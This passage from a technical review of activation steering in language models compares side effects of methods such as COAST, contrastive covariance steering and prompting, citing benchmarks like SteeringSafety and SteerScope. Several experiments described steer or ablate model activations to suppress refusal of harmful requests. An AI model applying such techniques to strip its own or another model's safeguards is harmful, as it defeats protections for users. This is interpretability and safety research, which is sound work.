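|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
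| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

Ablating the policy plane lowered refusal of harmful requests by 6.71, but ablating the harmful plane lowered refusal of requests against policy by only 0.21. The overlap between planes again only weakly predicted the size of the effect, with rank correlations of 0.46 in Llama-3-8B, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. The deceptive and sexual planes had the largest overlap in the Gemma table, yet ablating one lowered refusal of the other kind of request by 7.55, while ablating the other raised refusal of the first kind by 1.03.

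Opposite signs are weaker evidence against symmetric measures here than in the steering experiments. Unlike addition, ablation pushes activations in a direction that depends on which side of zero they started on, so two ablations can have opposite effects even if the overlap is the same both ways.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that some planes may have larger side effects than others because they lie closer to the directions that carry the decision to refuse or comply. This pattern often held in the smaller models, but the Gemma table contains clear exceptions. The copyright plane was closest to those directions, at an angle of 37 degrees, but the deceptive plane had more than twice the effect at 75 degrees. In several of the larger models, planes farther from those directions had stronger effects.

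Values within each row of the table are almost constant. The choice of plane to ablate accounts for about 98% of the variance in the size of the effects, whereas the steered behaviour accounted for at most 15% in the 67-behaviour matrices. This is probably because Sharma and colleagues measured all five kinds of refusal on the same scale, the choice between refusing and complying, so an ablation that shifts this choice shifts it for every kind of request. The 67 behaviours have separate scales and differ greatly in how easily steering changes them, so the size of an effect depends much more on which behaviour is affected.

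## Steering methods that account for correlated directions

If correlations between features cause side effects, steering methods that account for those correlations should cause fewer. Orthogonalising personality vectors helped only a little, but it only separates a few named traits from each other. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method, COAST, that is meant to protect all other features at once, without a list of them.

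### A cost for every change

COAST takes an activation vector h and a target direction d, both scaled to length one, and looks for a new vector x to replace h. For another feature with direction f, this changes the reading by f·(x − h). Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all the other features:

E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[f fᵀ].

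This is a quadratic form, in which the matrix Σ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. If the feature directions were spread evenly, the penalty would depend only on the length of the change. If many features point in similar directions, a change in that direction affects them all and is penalized more.

Minimizing damage alone would leave the activation unchanged, so COAST also sets the size of the effect on the target. The new vector x must have length one, and d·x must equal a chosen value α. The vectors that meet both conditions are like a circle of latitude on a globe with d at the pole. Among these vectors, which are all equally aligned with the target, COAST looks for the one that does the least damage. It then rescales that vector to the activation's original length.

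Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so Σ has to be approximated. A sparse autoencoder could supply a list of directions f_i, each weighted by its average squared strength c_i². Nguyen and colleagues decided against this because it requires a good autoencoder for every layer and treats the features as independent. They use the second-moment matrix of the activations instead. If h = Σ_i c_i f_i, this matrix is

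E[h hᵀ] = Σ_i E[c_i²] f_i f_iᵀ + Σ_{i≠j} E[c_i c_j] f_i f_jᵀ.

The first sum is what the list of separate features would give. The second has a term for every pair of features, and that term is large when both features are often strongly active together. Correlation in the data affects the method through these co-activation terms. The terms also depend on how common each feature is, so two independent features that are both common still have a positive average product.

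### Two coordinates with a covariance of 0.6

A two-dimensional example shows what the matrix does. In two dimensions, fixing both the length and the alignment would leave only two points to choose from, so this example drops the fixed length. Suppose the activations average zero, each coordinate has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The target is on the first axis, and we want to move by 1 along it. The change is then (1, t) for some t, and it costs

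1 + 1.2t + t².

Plain addition has t = 0 and a penalty of 1. The penalty is smallest at t = −0.6, where it falls to 0.64. With more dimensions, the change with the smallest penalty in this simplified problem is proportional to Σ⁻¹d. CARE made the same kind of correction to the direction it removed from an image generator, and the projection rule for memories also inverts a matrix of overlaps.

Whether the COAST solution, (1, −0.6), is better than plain addition depends on where the covariance comes from. Suppose first that it comes from overlap between the feature directions. Features A and B vary independently, A along (1, 0) with variance 0.64 and B along (0.6, 1) with variance 1, which gives the matrix above. Plain addition has the side effect of raising the reading of B by 0.6, while the COAST solution leaves that reading unchanged.

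Now suppose that it comes from correlation. A lies on the first axis and B on the second, each with variance 1, and their strengths have a correlation of 0.6. The matrix is the same, so the solution is still (1, −0.6). But plain addition now leaves B unchanged, while this solution lowers B by 0.6. With a list of separate features, the matrix would have been the identity and the solution would have been plain addition, so the co-activation terms cause this side effect.

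The second case still scores better under the formula because the formula penalises changes that point along typical activations. A and B rise and fall together in most activations, so the change with the smallest penalty partly avoids their shared direction. The input to a later layer that reads A + B would change by 0.4 instead of 1, but the input to a layer that reads A − B would change by 1.6 instead of 1.

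Even in the overlap case, the correction helps only if the network reads B along B's own direction. If the network uses the decorrelated probe (0, 1) instead, plain addition leaves B unchanged and the corrected change lowers it by 0.6.

### Should a correlate move too?

A change that followed the natural correlation would be (1, 0.6), because when the first coordinate is higher by 1, the second is higher by 0.6 on average. COAST's objective function equals 2.08 for this change, more than three times its minimum.

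*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It tries to keep steered activations within their normal range, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a distribution relative to how much the data vary in each direction. The method counts an activation as normal if its distance is below the 95th percentile. In the example, the squared distance uses Σ⁻¹ in place of Σ, which reverses the ranking of the three changes:

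| Change, starting from the centre | Cost in COAST | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.6) | 0.64 | 3.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| (1, 0.6) | 2.08 | 1.00 |

So the designer of a steering method has to choose whether to treat a change in a correlated feature as damage or as something the data would predict when the target changes. The right choice depends on what the user wants, which can't be determined from the activations. Few people who amplify "dog" would object if "animal" also increased. Someone who wants a model to be warm but not sycophantic is trying to break a correlation, and has to accept activations that are rare in the data. The general form of COAST lets users give more weight to features they want to protect, but they first have to identify those features.

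### How much the matrix helped

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, and counted how often this succeeded. They also measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, using 100 questions from each. They computed the matrix from 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

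In Qwen2.5-14B, the measured damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark. The data combine many steering strengths, which weakens this as evidence for the matrix. Stronger steering increases almost any measure of change and also lowers accuracy, so the plain squared length of the change might have predicted accuracy just as well. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

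COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition at the same success rate. Its success rate was up to 30% higher than that of Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. But the matrix is not the only difference between COAST and these methods. For example, Angular Steering used one direction throughout the network, while COAST used a separate direction at each point where it intervened.

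Comparing COAST with Slerp isolates the effect of the matrix. Slerp rotates h straight towards d until it reaches the same alignment, which is what COAST would do if it penalized every direction of change equally. The table shows averages over all steering strengths.

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
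| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The matrix made little difference. Most of the advantage over plain addition must come from things Slerp also does, such as preserving the length of the activations and steering them less when they barely point along the target direction. GSM8K was the only benchmark where COAST beat Slerp in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

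Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Slerp sometimes did better because COAST's steps were too large. The correction may also have been too small in most directions. In these experiments, COAST started from the Slerp solution and took a single step towards lower damage, using the matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. If the activations share a large common component, as the image representations in the memory experiments did, that component dominates the matrix and nearly every other direction gets a penalty close to zero. At the step size they used, a direction with 1% of the largest eigenvalue would be corrected by only about 0.6%. They also derive an exact solution, and testing it would show whether the matrix can reduce damage further.

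### Using other concepts to identify confounds

Xenos and colleagues use correlation at an earlier stage, when they build the steering vector. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, starts with examples of many concepts. For each concept c it computes a matrix S_c, which describes how the activations for that concept spread around the average of all the concept means. For the target concept t, it then forms

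A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts),

where r sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other concepts. The leading eigenvectors of A_t are directions along which the target's activations spread out and those of the other concepts mostly don't. The method subtracts the average of all the concept means from the target's mean and projects the result onto these directions.

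In the earlier experiment with skewed topics, the projected vector lost 12% of its score, compared with 46% without the projection, even though the method had no topic labels. The projected vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was only 0.07.

This method removes variation that other concepts share, treating it as a confound, and keeps variation specific to the target as part of the concept. A confound that occurs only with the target would therefore probably survive. Comparing the target with very similar concepts could instead remove part of the target concept. In tests, the first five to ten comparison concepts gave most of the benefit, and performance peaked at 20 and was lower at 50.

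Contrastive covariance steering beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks. It also beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion, but not on AxBench. There, out of a maximum of 2, prompting scored 0.97 against 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.03 against 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B. The only side effects the AxBench score covers are losses of fluency and relevance.

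### Entanglement among safety behaviours

Broader test suites look for those changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety and ability. They define entanglement as

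√(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over the datasets that don't belong to the target. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as much as harm.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong conversations, changed the most, along with moral and political judgement. Entanglement for these exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2%. The most consistent side effect was that models steered to refuse less also behaved worse socially, for example by becoming more sycophantic. That could reflect a correlation, since refusing a request and contradicting a user both go against what the user wants.

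Other side effects are harder to explain this way. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama, whereas an association between accuracy and politics in ordinary text would more naturally push both models the same way. Side effects also varied with the steering method. In Llama, two methods reduced unsupported claims, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them.

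Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain the entanglement, but they stress that this is only a hypothesis. They did not measure the correlations between these behaviours or the overlaps between their directions.

Two precautions reduced entanglement without changing the steering direction. The researchers normally rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The other precaution was conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it targets. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, and entanglement stayed close to the level with the filter. It worked poorly for bias because those prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so it often steered the model when it shouldn't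 have.

None of the five methods uses a matrix like COAST's to protect other features. Two of them steer along the direction in which the contrasting examples vary most, which could easily include correlates of the target. The benchmark shows that side effects among safety behaviours are common, but it therefore does not show whether accounting for correlation would reduce them.

### Steering compared with prompting

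*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. Its test suite, SteerScope, uses up to 500 target concepts. It rates how clearly the answers express the concept, from 0 to 2, and averages 11 measures of side effects, which cover areas such as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and safety.

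Some activation steering methods made the model express the concept more strongly than a prompt written for it did, but all of those methods also had larger average side effects. One of the strongest, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. In the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points but worsened the 11 side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

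Changing the weights on the side effects hardly changed the result. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one.

The table shows part of the trade-off for Gemma-2-9B on English prompts, with each method at a single strength chosen for its overall score. All three columns show changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

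| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt template | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means, shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

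Prompting can also have large side effects. The fixed template contained an instruction to include the concept even if it made no sense, and it produced much less relevant answers than the prompts written for each concept.

Neither COAST nor contrastive covariance steering was tested. The tested method most similar to COAST was Spherical Steering, which also rotates activations while preserving their length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) shows that Spherical Steering's basic rotation corresponds to assuming that activations with the target behaviour spread equally in all directions around their average, so it ignores correlation. Spherical Steering had almost no effect in SteerScope, but this is weak evidence about COAST. Yang and colleagues steered at a single layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues intervened twice in every layer.

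The linear probe is slightly better evidence of what correcting for correlation might do. As in Marks and Tegmark's comparison, the direction of such a probe is tilted to avoid interference, which in simple cases amounts to multiplying the difference of means by an inverse covariance matrix. In the larger model, the probe had about half the effect of the difference of means and less than half the loss of relevance, but slightly more loss of fluency. In the smaller model, it had about a third of the effect and over 40% of both losses. Neither result shows a clear improvement in the trade-off.

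SteerScope also found signs that some side effects depend on the direction of steering. In the smaller model, weak steering sometimes improved accuracy on MMLU, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. General disruption should lower accuracy in both directions, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the concepts and the abilities are entangled.

When the tests were repeated in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods still made the models express the concept about as strongly as in English. But in the smaller model, relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods with a substantial effect. Side effects can therefore be larger on inputs unlike those used to build the vector. A correction like COAST's could have the same weakness, because it protects the directions that were common in the text used to estimate its matrix.
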